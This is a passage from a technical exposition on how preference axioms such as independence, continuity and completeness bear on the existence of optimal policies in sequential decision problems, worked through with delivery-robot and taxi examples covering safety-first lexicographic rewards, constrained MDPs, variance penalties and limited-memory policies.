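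There is also a philosophical argument against giving up continuity while keeping independence. *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (Jensen, 2012) discusses Larry Temkin's version. It seems reasonable to refuse any gamble that risks disaster for a small gain, and to accept some gambles when the possible loss is small. But a series of small losses can add up to a disaster, so independence and transitivity imply that someone who accepts the small gambles must also accept some gamble that risks disaster for a small gain.

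For example, add a fourth outcome, *scratch*, in which the robot damages its paintwork. Suppose that the designer accepts these two gambles as break-even:

$$\textit{slow}\sim\tfrac12\textit{fast}+\tfrac12\textit{scratch},\qquad \textit{scratch}\sim\tfrac12\textit{slow}+\tfrac12\textit{crash}.$$

Replacing *scratch* in the first gamble with the second gives $\textit{slow}\sim\tfrac12\textit{fast}+\tfrac14\textit{slow}+\tfrac14\textit{crash}$. Independence lets us remove the quarter share of *slow* from both sides, which leaves

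$$\textit{slow}\sim\tfrac23\textit{fast}+\tfrac13\textit{crash}.$$

The designer has accepted a one-in-three chance of a crash to gain speed. Any break-even probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 lead to some gamble of this kind. A designer who refuses all such gambles and keeps the independence axiom must therefore find a point on the scale of damage below which no gamble is acceptable, even though the next outcome up is only slightly better. Such a cutoff is easier to defend if the forbidden event is a person's death than if it is damage that comes in degrees.

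### Judging by the worst run

Let $w(A)$ be the utility of the worst trajectory that has positive probability under $A$, and let $A\succeq B$ mean $w(A)\ge w(B)$. The relation is consistent because the worst case of a mixture is the worst of its parts' worst cases. Independence fails because *fast* is better than *slow*, but the two tie when each is mixed with *crash*. Continuity fails because no mixture of *fast* and *crash* is exactly as good as *slow*. The mixture is as bad as *crash* if *crash* has positive probability, and as good as *fast* otherwise.

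This rule ignores probabilities. If the path has even a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, it ties with a road on which half the runs crash. The rule makes more sense when nobody can put probabilities on what might happen. Blume and colleagues discuss it in that setting, under the name maximin, but even there they call it weak because it uses only an option's lowest utility. One refinement, leximin, then counts how often the lowest utility occurs. For example, suppose one option has utilities of 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four possible states of the world, and another has 30, 10, 70 and 10. Both have a minimum of 10, but leximin favours the first option because it reaches that minimum in one state rather than two.

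Two choices between risky roads show how the three goals differ. In the first choice, the roads are equally fast but have crash probabilities of 1% and 2%. In the second, both roads have a crash probability of 1%, but one is faster.

| Goal | 1% or 2% risk | Fast or slow, both 1% | Axioms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | 1% | Tie | Independence, continuity |
| Speed as a tie-breaker | 1% | Fast | Continuity |
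| Worst run | Tie | Tie | Independence, continuity |

### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how to represent a relation that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but perhaps not continuity. Each outcome gets a list of numbers $(u_1,\dots,u_K)$ instead of a single utility. Of two distributions, the preferred one has the higher expected value in the first entry where their expected values differ. Such lists exist if and only if the relation satisfies the first three axioms. When continuity also holds, one entry is enough.

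The tie-breaking goal gives *fast* the list (0, 10), *slow* (0, 6) and *crash* (−1, 0). The road, with its 1% chance of a crash, has the expected list (−0.01, 9.9), and the path has (0, 6). The path is better because its first entry is higher, so the second entries don't matter.

Preferences determine these lists less precisely than they determine an ordinary utility. As before, we can multiply an entry by a positive number or add a constant to it in every list, but we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 1,000 times the first entry to the second changes the list for *crash* to (−1, −1,000) but changes no preferences, because the second entry counts only when the first entries tie. The second number for *crash* therefore doesn't measure how bad a crash is.

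Independence means that a preference between two distributions depends only on the difference between them. For the robot, two numbers describe that difference, the change in the probability of *crash* and the change in the probability of *fast*, so each difference is a point on a plane. A change is an improvement if it lowers the probability of a crash, or if it leaves that probability the same and raises the probability of a fast delivery. The improvements fill one side of a line and half of the line itself. One linear function separates the two sides of the line, and a second separates the better half of the line from the worse half, which is why the goal needs a list of functions. If continuity held, every change on the dividing line would be a tie, so one function would be enough.

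Blume and colleagues sketch the general proof, which repeats this step. They separate the changes for the better from the changes for the worse, then do the same with those left on the boundary. Each round removes at least one dimension. Differences between distributions over $n$ outcomes have $n-1$ dimensions, so $n-1$ entries are always enough. Some goals need all of them. For example, a version of leximin for distributions minimises the probability of the worst trajectory, then that of the second worst, and so on. With 32 trajectories, it needs 31 entries.

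Infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely long lists. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the lists more directly and explains the hierarchy by sorting the intervals between outcomes into classes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, extend the idea to relations that are also incomplete. The unacceptable-risk goal and the worst-run goal both have optimal policies, but Hausner's theorem doesn't cover them because they violate independence.

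### Safety first over many steps

Hausner's theorem applies to whole outcomes and does not fix how many entries each list has. In 2025 Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which each list has exactly two, and showed how to build the lists step by step. They assume Hausner's three axioms, continuity among safe outcomes, and the Safety First axiom described earlier, which ranks any distribution with a chance of the unsafe outcome below every safe one. They also assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. It follows that the designer prefers the distribution with the higher probability of safety. If those probabilities are equal, the designer prefers whichever is better given that the run is safe.

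Safety First by itself only compares safe options with risky ones. Independence extends it to pairs of risky options. If one road has a 1% chance of a crash and another has a 2% chance, independence lets us set aside the 1% chance they share. In the remaining cases, the first road always leads to a delivery, while the second sometimes leads to a crash. The first road is therefore better in those cases by Safety First, and better overall by independence.

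The unacceptable-risk goal also satisfies Safety First, since it places every safe distribution above every risky one. But it does not satisfy independence, so it ranks equally risky options as equal, whatever their other merits. For example, if a fast road and a slow road each carry a 1% chance of a crash, their two-entry lists are (−0.01, 9.9) and (−0.01, 5.94). A designer whose preferences satisfy all of Shakerinava and colleagues' assumptions prefers the fast road, but the two roads tie under the unacceptable-risk goal. Safety First with independence is therefore the more useful goal wherever some risk is unavoidable.

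To extend the lists to sequences of transitions, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, in the version that allows terminal transitions. An unsafe transition has the list (−1, 0) whatever follows it, and a safe terminal transition $t$ has the list $(0,r(t))$. For any other transition $t$ followed by a distribution $A$,

$$u(t\cdot A)=\Big(u_1(A),\ \big(1+u_1(A)\big)\,r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u_2(A)\Big),$$

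where $\gamma(t)$ is a positive multiplier. The first entry is the probability of safety minus 1, so $1+u_1(A)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. The reward for $t$ counts only in that case. Suppose that loading a parcel has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1, and that the robot then takes the road, with its list of (−0.01, 9.9). The whole run has the list (−0.01, 0.99 × 2 + 9.9) = (−0.01, 11.88).

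A crash therefore cancels every reward the robot collected before it. A crash after a hundred deliveries is as bad as one during the first delivery, and the first entry has no discount, so postponing a crash gains nothing. Some designers would disagree, since a robot that crashes after years of service has at least done the work.

The paper illustrates the recursion with a four-step planning problem. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome, and grey states give rewards. A route that leaves one coloured state is therefore safe with probability 0.9, and a route that leaves two is safe with probability 0.81. From the green state, the best policy goes left and gives up a high reward on the right, because the left is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right, where the total reward is higher. The planner has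 to keep track of both the probability of safety and the total reward at every state.

Shakerinava and colleagues then prove that every finite Markov decision process with rewards of this kind, with any number of entries, has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. They handle one entry at a time, finding the actions that are best for the first entry in each state, discarding the others, and solving the smaller problem for the second entry. Constrained objectives, which limit risk instead of prioritizing it, can require a random policy or one that depends on where the agent starts.

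The proof assumes that every entry has a multiplier below 1, so that endless runs have finite values. In the safety-first recursion, the first entry's multiplier is 1 for every transition that isn't terminal, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the paper's main case. The conclusion may well hold there, since the first entry is a probability and can't grow without limit, but proving it would take a separate argument. For runs of a fixed length, such as the four-step example, Colaço Carr and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees an optimal policy.

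### Whether a large penalty would do

No ordinary reward matches the safety-first goal in all environments, even if the designer makes the penalty for a crash enormous. With rewards of 10 for a fast delivery and 6 for a slow one, we found earlier that the penalty must exceed $4/q-10$ to keep the robot off a road with crash probability $q$. That threshold is 390 for a 1% risk and 3,990 for a 0.1% risk, and it grows without bound as the risk falls. Every finite penalty is therefore too small for some low enough risk.

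The difficulty is worse when the alternative is also risky, because the choice then depends on the difference in risk. If the path has a 1% chance of a crash and the road has a 1.001% chance, the penalty must exceed 395,990 to keep the robot off the road. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a drawing of an agent that has to get past an unsafe region. The agent cuts across part of the region to shorten its journey if it is given a penalty, but goes all the way round if safety comes first.

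But the engineer is right within a single known environment. With finitely many observations and actions and a finite horizon, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest positive difference in risk between them. A large enough penalty makes that difference outweigh any gain in speed. Similar rewards work for the worst-run goal if the penalty grows by a large enough factor with each worse outcome. With *fast* at −1, *slow* at −200 and *crash* at −40,000, the road has an expected reward of about −401 and the path has −200, so the robot takes the path.

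If crashes happen once in a million runs, a robot that learns from a huge crash penalty may make hundreds of thousands of trips before it discovers that the road is dangerous. An agent that puts safety first also has to find out that crashes can happen, so this delay isn't a reason to prefer lists of numbers to a single reward. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic optimisation remains challenging, and a single reward at least lets the designer use standard algorithms.

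### A reward made for one environment

In a fixed environment, a history-based reward can make any deterministic policy $\pi$ optimal, whatever goal the policy serves. As in the earlier case of a policy that depends only on the state, the reward can be 1 for each action that agrees with $\pi$ and 0 for any other. The objection also extends to the whole set of optimal policies. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, for a total and consistent relation, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions from a certain set of best actions at each attainable history. A reward of 1 for every action in that set and 0 for any other therefore gives the same optimal policies as the relation.

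This shows that "no reward" means that no reward expresses the preference relation, not that no reward could lead an agent to the right behaviour in a given environment. But to write down the reward in the objection, the designer must already know the best actions, and finding them takes the backward induction that the reward was supposed to replace. Bowling and colleagues' objection to goals stated as policies therefore applies here too.

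Such a reward also goes out of date when the environment changes, just as a ranking of policies does. Suppose the road was icy when the designer worked out the best actions, but later becomes perfectly safe. All three goals then favour the road, but the robot still earns its reward for taking the path.

The reward can also rank suboptimal policies badly. Over ten decisions, a policy that makes one dangerous choice and otherwise copies the optimal policy earns 9, while a policy that makes two harmless detours earns 8. If training falls short of the optimal policy, the reward favours the dangerous policy over the harmless one.

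The case for a large penalty is stronger, because a designer can choose the penalty without knowing the best policy. The designer needs only an upper limit on how much speed could be worth and a lower bound on the differences in risk that the robot will face. A designer who can't give that lower bound, or who expects the robot to work somewhere new, still needs the preference itself.

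## Goals that break independence or completeness

Refusing unacceptable risk, using speed as a tie-breaker and judging by the worst run all satisfy consistency, so each goal has an optimal policy. Many ordinary goals do not. Designers often want a system to do as well as it can within a budget, or to perform steadily, and either goal can leave an agent with no policy that is best from every attainable history. The same can happen when a designer cares about two things but has no rule for trading one against the other.

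### A limit on an average

Suppose that a solar-powered delivery robot should earn as much as possible while, on average, using no more energy than it collects. Let $r_1$ be its earnings in a day and $r_2$ the energy it collects minus the energy it uses. The designer wants the highest expected $r_1$ among distributions whose expected $r_2$ is at least 0, and prefers every distribution that meets this limit to every one that breaks it. A day can go in three ways:

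| Trajectory | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$: long trip | 10 | −1 |
| $y$: short trip | 2 | 1 |
| $z$: parked all day | 0 | 3 |

The short trip $y$ is better than the long trip $x$, because $x$ breaks the limit. Mixing each equally with a parked day $z$ reverses this preference, so the relation is inconsistent. The mixture $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12z$ earns 5 on average with an energy surplus of 1, while $\tfrac12y+\tfrac12z$ earns 1 with a surplus of 2. Both meet the limit, so the mixture with the long trip is better because it earns more.

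This inconsistency matters if orders arrive on only half of all days. Without an order the robot stays parked, and with one it chooses between the two trips. From the start of the day, the best policy is to take the long trip whenever an order arrives. But once an order has arrived, a parked day is no longer possible, so taking the long trip for certain breaks the limit. The best choice is then to toss a fair coin between the trips, which earns 6 on average with an energy balance of exactly 0. No policy is best both from the start of the day and after an order arrives, so none is optimal.

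Continuity also fails, because the designer prefers $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, but no mixture of $y$ and $x$ is exactly as good as $z$. A mixture that is at least half $y$ meets the limit and earns at least 2, so it is better than $z$. Any other mixture breaks the limit and is worse than $z$.

Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion using an agent that chooses between L and R twice. The totals $(r_1,r_2)$ are (1, −1) for LL, (0, −1) for LR, (1, −1) for RL and (0, 1) for RR. An equal mixture of RL and RR has expected totals of (½, 0), so it is preferred to LL. When each of these options is mixed equally with RR, the totals become (¼, ½) for the RL and RR mixture and (½, 0) for LL, and the preference reverses. Their continuity example mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit, although its $r_2$ is 1. Using LR instead fixes the argument.

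Such goals also violate the consequence of independence that Bowling and colleagues find much harder to reject than independence itself, which they call sequential consistency. Write $C[h\to A]$ for the distribution $C$ with everything that follows the history $h$ replaced by $A$. Then

$$h\cdot A\succ h\cdot B\iff C[h\to A]\succ C[h\to B].$$

This makes sense only if $C$ reaches $h$ with positive probability, since otherwise the replacement changes nothing. For the robot, $h$ is the arrival of an order. The short trip is better after $h$, but the plan that includes the long trip is better overall.

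The principle seems right if the designer cares about a single day. It is less convincing if the robot works all year, because the parked days then actually happen and charge the battery. But the designer can then treat the whole year as one trajectory. A goal such as earning as much as possible without risking a deficit at the end of the year has the same form as the unacceptable-risk goal, and an optimal policy exists, but the robot has to keep track of how much energy it has saved.

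A limit of zero on crash probability does not cause this kind of reversal either. A parked day can offset a long trip because its energy surplus is positive, but no outcome has a negative crash probability that could offset another's risk. In the unsafe-region example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a limit of zero therefore leads to the same route as putting safety first, while a positive limit may let the agent cut across the region.

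### Why a weighted sum falls short

Instead of imposing the limit, one could maximise $r_1+\lambda r_2$ for some positive $\lambda$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows why this can fail even with the best $\lambda$. In its example, the agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its immediate reward counts. In the left state, staying gives 0 on both rewards, while moving right gives 1 on the first and −1 on the second. In the right state, every action gives 1 on both. The second reward must average at least 0.

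Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. When it starts there, it can move right a quarter of the time without breaking the limit. Its expected first reward is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, and its expected second reward is exactly 0. The best deterministic policy that meets the limit always stays on the left, and its expected first reward is only 0.2. If the agent starts on the left at most half the time, it can always move right, and if it always starts on the left, it can never move right. The best policy therefore depends on the starting probabilities and may have to be random.

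With a penalty of $\lambda$ for moving right, moving right is worth $1-\lambda$ and staying is worth 0. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent should always move, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, it should always stay. At $\lambda=1$ every policy ties, including those that break the limit, so no $\lambda$ makes the policy that moves a quarter of the time the only optimal one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but the opponent could exploit any strategy except equal play.

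Learning algorithms can avoid this problem by changing the penalty during training, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it when the agent is well within the limit. Szepesvári argues that the penalty must adjust faster than the policy. In his simulation, the probability of one action should have settled at 1/2. It did when the penalty adjusted faster, but it kept swinging between its extremes when the policy adjusted faster. He reports that nearly all the papers that used two speeds had the policy adjust faster, though he had not seen a complete analysis of the method with the faster penalty.

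*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These include constrained problems and learning from an expert's example. The paper shows that a stationary reward, one that depends only on the state and action and never changes, cannot express these goals. A reward with a changing penalty is consistent with this result because it is not stationary.

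If the designer knows the environment, a linear program can find the best constrained policy without a Lagrange multiplier. Its variables are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state, and both the limits and the expected return are linear in those frequencies. The resulting policy may be random, which some users will not accept. Szepesvári notes that random choices make a system harder to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder, because even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

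His proof turns a map of one-way streets with $N$ corners into a decision problem. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen corner, and each step of delay halves a reward's value. A route that returns to the chosen corner every $N$ steps has a total value of $1/(1-2^{-N})$. An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly that total. A deterministic policy then meets both limits only if it visits every corner once before returning, and finding such a tour is a standard hard problem.

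### A penalty for variance

A designer who wants steady performance might score a policy by its mean total reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Bowling and colleagues describe a simple case in which a coin flip gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. With $\lambda=4$, the four deterministic policies have the following scores.

| Policy | Total if coin gives 0 | Total if coin gives 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
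|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Copy the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The best plan is to cancel the coin's effect by choosing the opposite of its outcome. Random policies do no better, because mixing two distributions never lowers the variance below the average of their variances.

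Now suppose the coin has given 1. The agent can choose 1 and finish with a total of 2, which scores 2, or choose 0 and finish with a total of 1, which scores 1. Both totals are certain, so there is no variance left to reduce and the agent should choose 1. But the plan that was best from the start chooses 0 here, so no policy is best from every history.

This goal also breaks consistency. A certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1, but mixing each equally with another trajectory that totals 1 reverses the order, giving scores of 0.5 and 1 respectively. Continuity holds because the score changes smoothly as the proportions of a mixture change.

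The best plan, which is to cancel the coin, never leads to a higher total than always choosing 1, and half the time it leads to a lower one. Other measures of risk have the same conflict without ever favoring such a plan. One is the worst-half rule, which, as we saw, prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 10, but reverses that preference when a certain 10 replaces whichever option is chosen half the time. Under this rule, an agent that gets 10 half the time and otherwise faces this choice should plan to gamble, but then take the certain 1 once it has missed the first 10.

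### Commitment and re-planning

One response is to choose the best plan at the start and follow it whatever happens. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, call such objectives "resolute". A machine that runs a stored policy can easily commit in this way, though people find it difficult. Commitment also makes sense when the designer cares about many runs at once. If there are a thousand robots and a penalty on the spread of their totals, a robot whose coin gave 1 should not take the extra point, because doing so would widen the spread.

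The difficulty lies in finding the plan. Bellman's equation no longer applies, and the number of policies grows too quickly to check them all. Mirzanejad and colleagues illustrate the choice with two plans:

- The cautious plan has a total of 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise.
- The aggressive plan has a total of 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise.

The aggressive plan has the higher mean, 26 against 18.7. Squaring the probability of the good outcome nearly doubles the weight on disaster under either plan. The weights on the good and bad outcomes become 0.9801 and 0.0199 for the cautious plan, and 0.81 and 0.19 for the aggressive one. The cautious plan then scores higher, 17.4 against 13.4.

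Their algorithm sorts a policy's possible totals from best to worst, divides them into slices of probability and keeps only the average of each slice. It works backward with these averages to find a candidate policy. It then computes the candidate's full distribution of totals, up to a known rounding error, and accepts the candidate only if its score, measured from the start, is better than the previous one's. More slices give a closer approximation. In the reported tests, the method either certified its solution or bounded how far it might be from the best.

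The agent could instead re-plan at every step. In the coin example it would always choose 1, which is best after the toss but scores only 0.5 when judged from the start. An agent that foresaw this would give up almost half a point before the toss to fix its later choice, since a guaranteed total of 0.51 scores more than 0.5. Giving up points to restrict its future options looks wasteful. Re-planning is still the right response if the designer dislikes only uncertainty about what is yet to happen, because none remains after the toss.

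### Carrying the past reward

Bowling and colleagues attribute the coin example to a failure of their fifth axiom and propose to fix it by adding information about the past to the state. The agent does need to remember what the coin gave to cancel it, but memory alone does not remove the conflict, because an agent that remembers the 1 and then applies the same mean-variance score to what can still happen will choose another 1. The example also violates independence, so no reward can express the preference, even one that depends on the whole history.

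Memory does help if the designer also fixes a target. The variance of a total $X$ is the smallest value that the expected squared distance from a number $b$ can take, and it occurs when $b$ is the mean. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X)=\max_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[X-\lambda(X-b)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $b$, the right side is an ordinary expected utility, so the agent can work backward as usual if it keeps track of the total so far. With $\lambda=4$ and $b=1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −4, 1 and −2. After the coin gives 1, adding another 1 has a utility of −2 and adding nothing has a utility of 1, so cancelling the coin is now best from every history. The designer can solve the problem for different values of $b$ and keep the solution with the highest score, which here comes from $b=1$.

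This method uses the reward to commit the agent to its original plan, by measuring every total against a target that the coin toss cannot change. But the right target depends on the environment. If the coin gave 0 or 3 instead, the target would have to change, even though the preference for a high mean and a low variance would be the same.

### Preferences built recursively

The remaining response is to allow only goals for which the conflict cannot arise. One way to build such a goal is to apply a risk measure in stages. The agent first evaluates its last choice, replaces everything after that point with the resulting number, and then applies the same rule one step earlier.

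The worst-half rule can be applied in stages, so that the values of the later choices are used to compare plans at the start. After missing the first 10, playing safe is worth 1 and gambling is worth 0. At the start, the safe plan then offers an even chance of 10 or 1, and the gambling plan offers an even chance of 10 or 0. Their worst halves are worth 1 and 0, so playing safe is now better at both points. However, the staged rule values the gambling plan at 0, although the worst half of that plan's totals averages 5. Mirzanejad and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between a goal that is easy to compute with and a goal that matches what the designer intended.

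Applying the variance penalty in stages does not work, because working backward requires a rule under which improving a later value never lowers the overall score. In the coin example, raising the value after a 1 from 1 to 2 lowers the score at the start from 1 to 0.5.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) makes this requirement an axiom, called dynamic consistency. If two plans begin with the same action, and the first continues at least as well as the second after every possible next state, then the first must be at least as good now. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and some further conditions, the axiom gives a recursive formula for the value of a plan. One part of the formula combines the possible futures into a single value, and another combines that value with the present.

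These preferences can still depend on the past. A person who has grown used to a high income may value a given meal less, and someone who has just lost money may become more cautious. Haskell allows for both, because a change in preferences causes no conflict if the earlier preferences account for it. He obtains a Bellman equation whose state includes whatever part of the past still affects the preferences.

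Dynamic consistency is weaker than the consistency that the existence theorem requires. It concerns only chance events that the environment contains, with their actual probabilities, whereas the theorem's condition also covers every mixture the designer could imagine. The staged worst-half rule is dynamically consistent but violates the theorem's condition. An agent can therefore plan backward with some inconsistent goals, provided the inconsistency never appears between one step and the next.

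### Options with no common scale

An agent can also lack an optimal policy because its designer has no view on how some distributions compare, as with the delivery robot judged on both speed and safety. Bowling and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi between an airport and a university, which should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. If we set safety aside, the designer might prefer one distribution to another only if it does at least as well on both punctuality and energy efficiency. If the only two policies have expected scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on these measures, neither is optimal.

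This relation is transitive and satisfies independence in full, so completeness is the only one of the theorem's conditions that fails. Both policies are still reasonable choices, since nothing is better than either. A policy $\pi$ is undominated if there is no attainable history $h$ and no other policy $\pi'$ with

$$D^{\pi'}(h)\succ D^{\pi}(h).$$

When the goal is a set of expected utilities, an undominated policy is usually called "Pareto optimal". If the preference relation is complete, the undominated policies are exactly the optimal ones.

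The taxi has an undominated policy whenever the horizon and the sets of observations and actions are finite. The designer can add the two scores, using any positive weights, and find a policy that maximises the total from every history. A policy that did better on one score without doing worse on the other would have a higher total, so no such policy can exist.

A policy can make an undominated choice at every history and still be dominated overall. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two choices the taxi faces. After heads it can score (4, 0) or (0, 1), and after tails it can score (0, 4) or (1, 0). Neither option dominates the other in either case. But choosing (0, 1) after heads and (1, 0) after tails averages (0.5, 0.5), while the other two options average (2, 2). The one-step test for optimality therefore has no counterpart here. The taxi avoids the mistake if it weights the two scores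 the same way after heads as after tails.

Choosing at random between policies can also help, which it never could under a total, consistent preorder. Suppose a third policy scores (0.4, 0.4). It is incomparable with (1, 0) and with (0, 1), but tossing a fair coin between those two gives (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both scores. No weighted sum would select the third policy either, since its total is 0.4 times the combined weight, and one of the other two always has a total of at least half the combined weight.

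### Incomparable is not the same as equal

Incomparable options cannot be treated as ties. If two options were equally good, slightly improving one would make it better than the other. But improving (1, 0) to (1.1, 0) does not make it better than (0, 1), because it is still worse on energy. If (0, 1) were tied with both (1, 0) and (1.1, 0), transitivity would make those two equally good, although (1.1, 0) is better.

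A single utility can guide an agent even when preferences are incomplete, the case that Aumann studied in 1962. If the designer strictly prefers one option to another, a weighted sum of the taxi's scores gives the preferred option the higher number. However, a higher number does not show that the designer prefers that option, because the weighted sum also ranks pairs that the designer did not rank.

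An agent can swap equally good options any number of times without harm, but if it swaps incomparable options just as freely, it could end up with something worse than it had at first. For example, it could exchange (1.1, 0) for (0, 1), and then (0, 1) for (1, 0). Fixed weights would prevent this, as would a rule that the agent must remember what it has given up and refuse any exchange that leaves it with something worse than one of those options.

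## Limited memory and states derived from goals

An agent may need to remember what it has given up, but no real agent can remember everything. Real agents instead act on a summary of their history, such as the last few messages of a conversation or a running total of the energy used.

Colaço Carr and colleagues represent the summary by a feature map $\phi$, which assigns one of finitely many features to each history, such as the last $k$ observations and the $k-1$ actions between them. A feature-based policy has the same action probabilities after any two histories of the same length that share a feature. It can still depend on the step number, because the definition only compares histories of equal length. An agent with such a policy may or may not be able to do as well as one that remembers the full history.

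### When forgetting costs nothing

Let $\pi$ be an optimal policy. The optimal action set $\mathcal{A}^*(h)$ contains every action $a$ for which $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ is at least as good as $D^\pi(h\cdot a')$ for all actions $a'$. If the preference relation is total and consistent, as the existence theorem requires, this set is the same for every optimal policy. This is because any two optimal policies are equally good at every longer history, and by consistency they are still equally good after averaging over the next observation.

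Proposition 25 of Colaço Carr and colleagues is that some feature-based policy is optimal if and only if, for each attainable history $h$ of length less than $T$,

$$\bigcap_{h'}\mathcal{A}^*(h')\neq\emptyset,$$

where $h'$ ranges over the attainable histories with the same length and feature as $h$. In other words, histories that the agent cannot tell apart must share a best action. The "if" half is straightforward, because a policy that always takes a shared best action is optimal.

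No policy based on location alone is optimal for the robot that should drive to a customer by one road and return by the other. At the customer's door, it should return by the south road if it came by the north road, and vice versa. The two histories have the same feature, the robot's location, but no best action in common. One extra bit that records the outward road is enough to make an optimal policy possible.

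A robot that always leaves by the north road and returns by the south road needs no such bit and never fails. The only reason its policy isn't optimal is that the robot would return by the wrong road if it had left by the south road. A designer who is sure that the robot will follow its policy from the start can therefore use less memory than the proposition requires. The proposition also doesn't help to choose a limited policy when none is optimal.

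### A check on the "only if" half

The "only if" half fails for some total, consistent relations. Suppose that a designer judges each distribution by its best possible trajectory:

$$b(A)=\max\{u(\omega):A(\omega)>0\},\qquad A\succeq B\iff b(A)\ge b(B).$$

The relation is total because $b$ is a number. It is consistent because a mixture's best case is the better of its parts' best cases, so improving one part cannot lower $b$.

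Now suppose the robot first sees a label reading "north" or "south", each with probability 1/2, and then drives north or south. A delivery in the direction on the label has utility 1, and a trip the wrong way has utility 0. The feature map discards the label, so the robot must use the same action probabilities whichever label it sees. The table gives the best-case utility of each policy.

| Label | Drive north | Drive south | Toss a coin |
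|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin is optimal, because its best case is 1 after either label and no policy can do better. But the optimal action sets are {north} and {south}, which have no action in common, so the proposition wrongly implies that no feature-based policy is optimal.

The error comes from Corollary 22, which the proposition relies on. The corollary states that a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only actions from the optimal action set at each attainable history. The proof of the "only if" half cites the existence theorem, but that theorem shows only that a policy is optimal if it passes the one-step test. It doesn't rule out an optimal policy that sometimes takes a worse action, as the coin-tossing robot does half the time. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the same statements (Corollary 21 and Proposition 24) and the same argument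 in the conference proceedings, so the example applies there too.

Full independence restores both claims. If a policy takes a strictly worse action with positive probability at some history, replacing that action with a best one makes the whole mixture strictly better, so the policy wasn't optimal. Both claims also hold under the weaker condition that mixing a distribution with a strictly worse one always makes it worse. The unacceptable-risk, tie-breaking and worst-run goals all meet this condition, although the first and last violate independence. For deterministic policies, the claims hold under any total, consistent relation, because these policies don't mix actions.

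The correction also affects the earlier argument that a reward of 1 for every best action and 0 for any other has the same optimal policies as the preference relation, because that argument relied on Corollary 22. For the best-case goal, every policy that maximises this reward is still optimal, but the coin toss is also optimal and does not maximise it.

### Goals that depend only on frequencies

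Checking the proposition's condition requires the optimal actions at every history, which is the long calculation that a summary was supposed to avoid. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore look for simpler conditions that guarantee a shared best action. The first concerns the goal. Let $X_t$ be the feature at step $t$ and $A_t$ the action, and choose non-negative weights $\gamma_t$ that are not all zero. The weighted frequency of a feature–action pair $(x,a)$ under a distribution $D$ is

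$$f(x,a\mid D)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_t\,\mathbb{P}_D(X_t=x,\,A_t=a)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_t}.$$

With equal weights, this is the expected share of steps on which the pair occurs. Weights that shrink by a constant factor give the discounted frequency. (Colaço Carr and colleagues number the weights from 1 in their definition, which would leave out the first action, so the sum here starts from 0.)

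A preference depends only on these frequencies if there is a relation $\succeq_\circ$ on distributions over feature–action pairs such that

$$A\succeq B\iff f(\cdot\mid A)\succeq_\circ f(\cdot\mid B).$$

A preference based only on feature frequencies can miss important differences in behavior. Suppose two robots each toss a coin to choose their outward road. The first always returns by the road it didn't take, and the second always returns by the same road. If the feature is the location and the weights are equal, each combination of place and road has frequency 1/4 for both robots. A frequency-based preference must therefore rank them equally, although the designer considers one perfect and the other useless. The frequencies differ if the feature also records the outward road.

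Frequencies also reflect the total number of visits rather than the number of runs in which a visit occurs. If one run in ten has ten dangerous steps and the rest have none, the frequency of dangerous steps is the same as if every run had one. A designer who cares about the chance that a run contains any danger needs a feature that registers only the first dangerous step in each run.

The second condition, the Markov Feature Assumption, concerns the environment. If two attainable histories of the same length share a feature, then

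- each action leads to the same probabilities for the next observation, and
- each action and next observation lead to the same next feature.

If a door opens only because the agent pressed a switch twenty steps ago, the latest observation fails the first requirement. A feature that stores only the observation from two steps back fails the second, because the agent can't update it without knowing the observation from one step back. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the assumption strong and leave relaxing it to future work.

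Both conditions matter. In the two-road example, the robot's location is enough to predict what happens next but not to express the goal.

### Why the two conditions are enough

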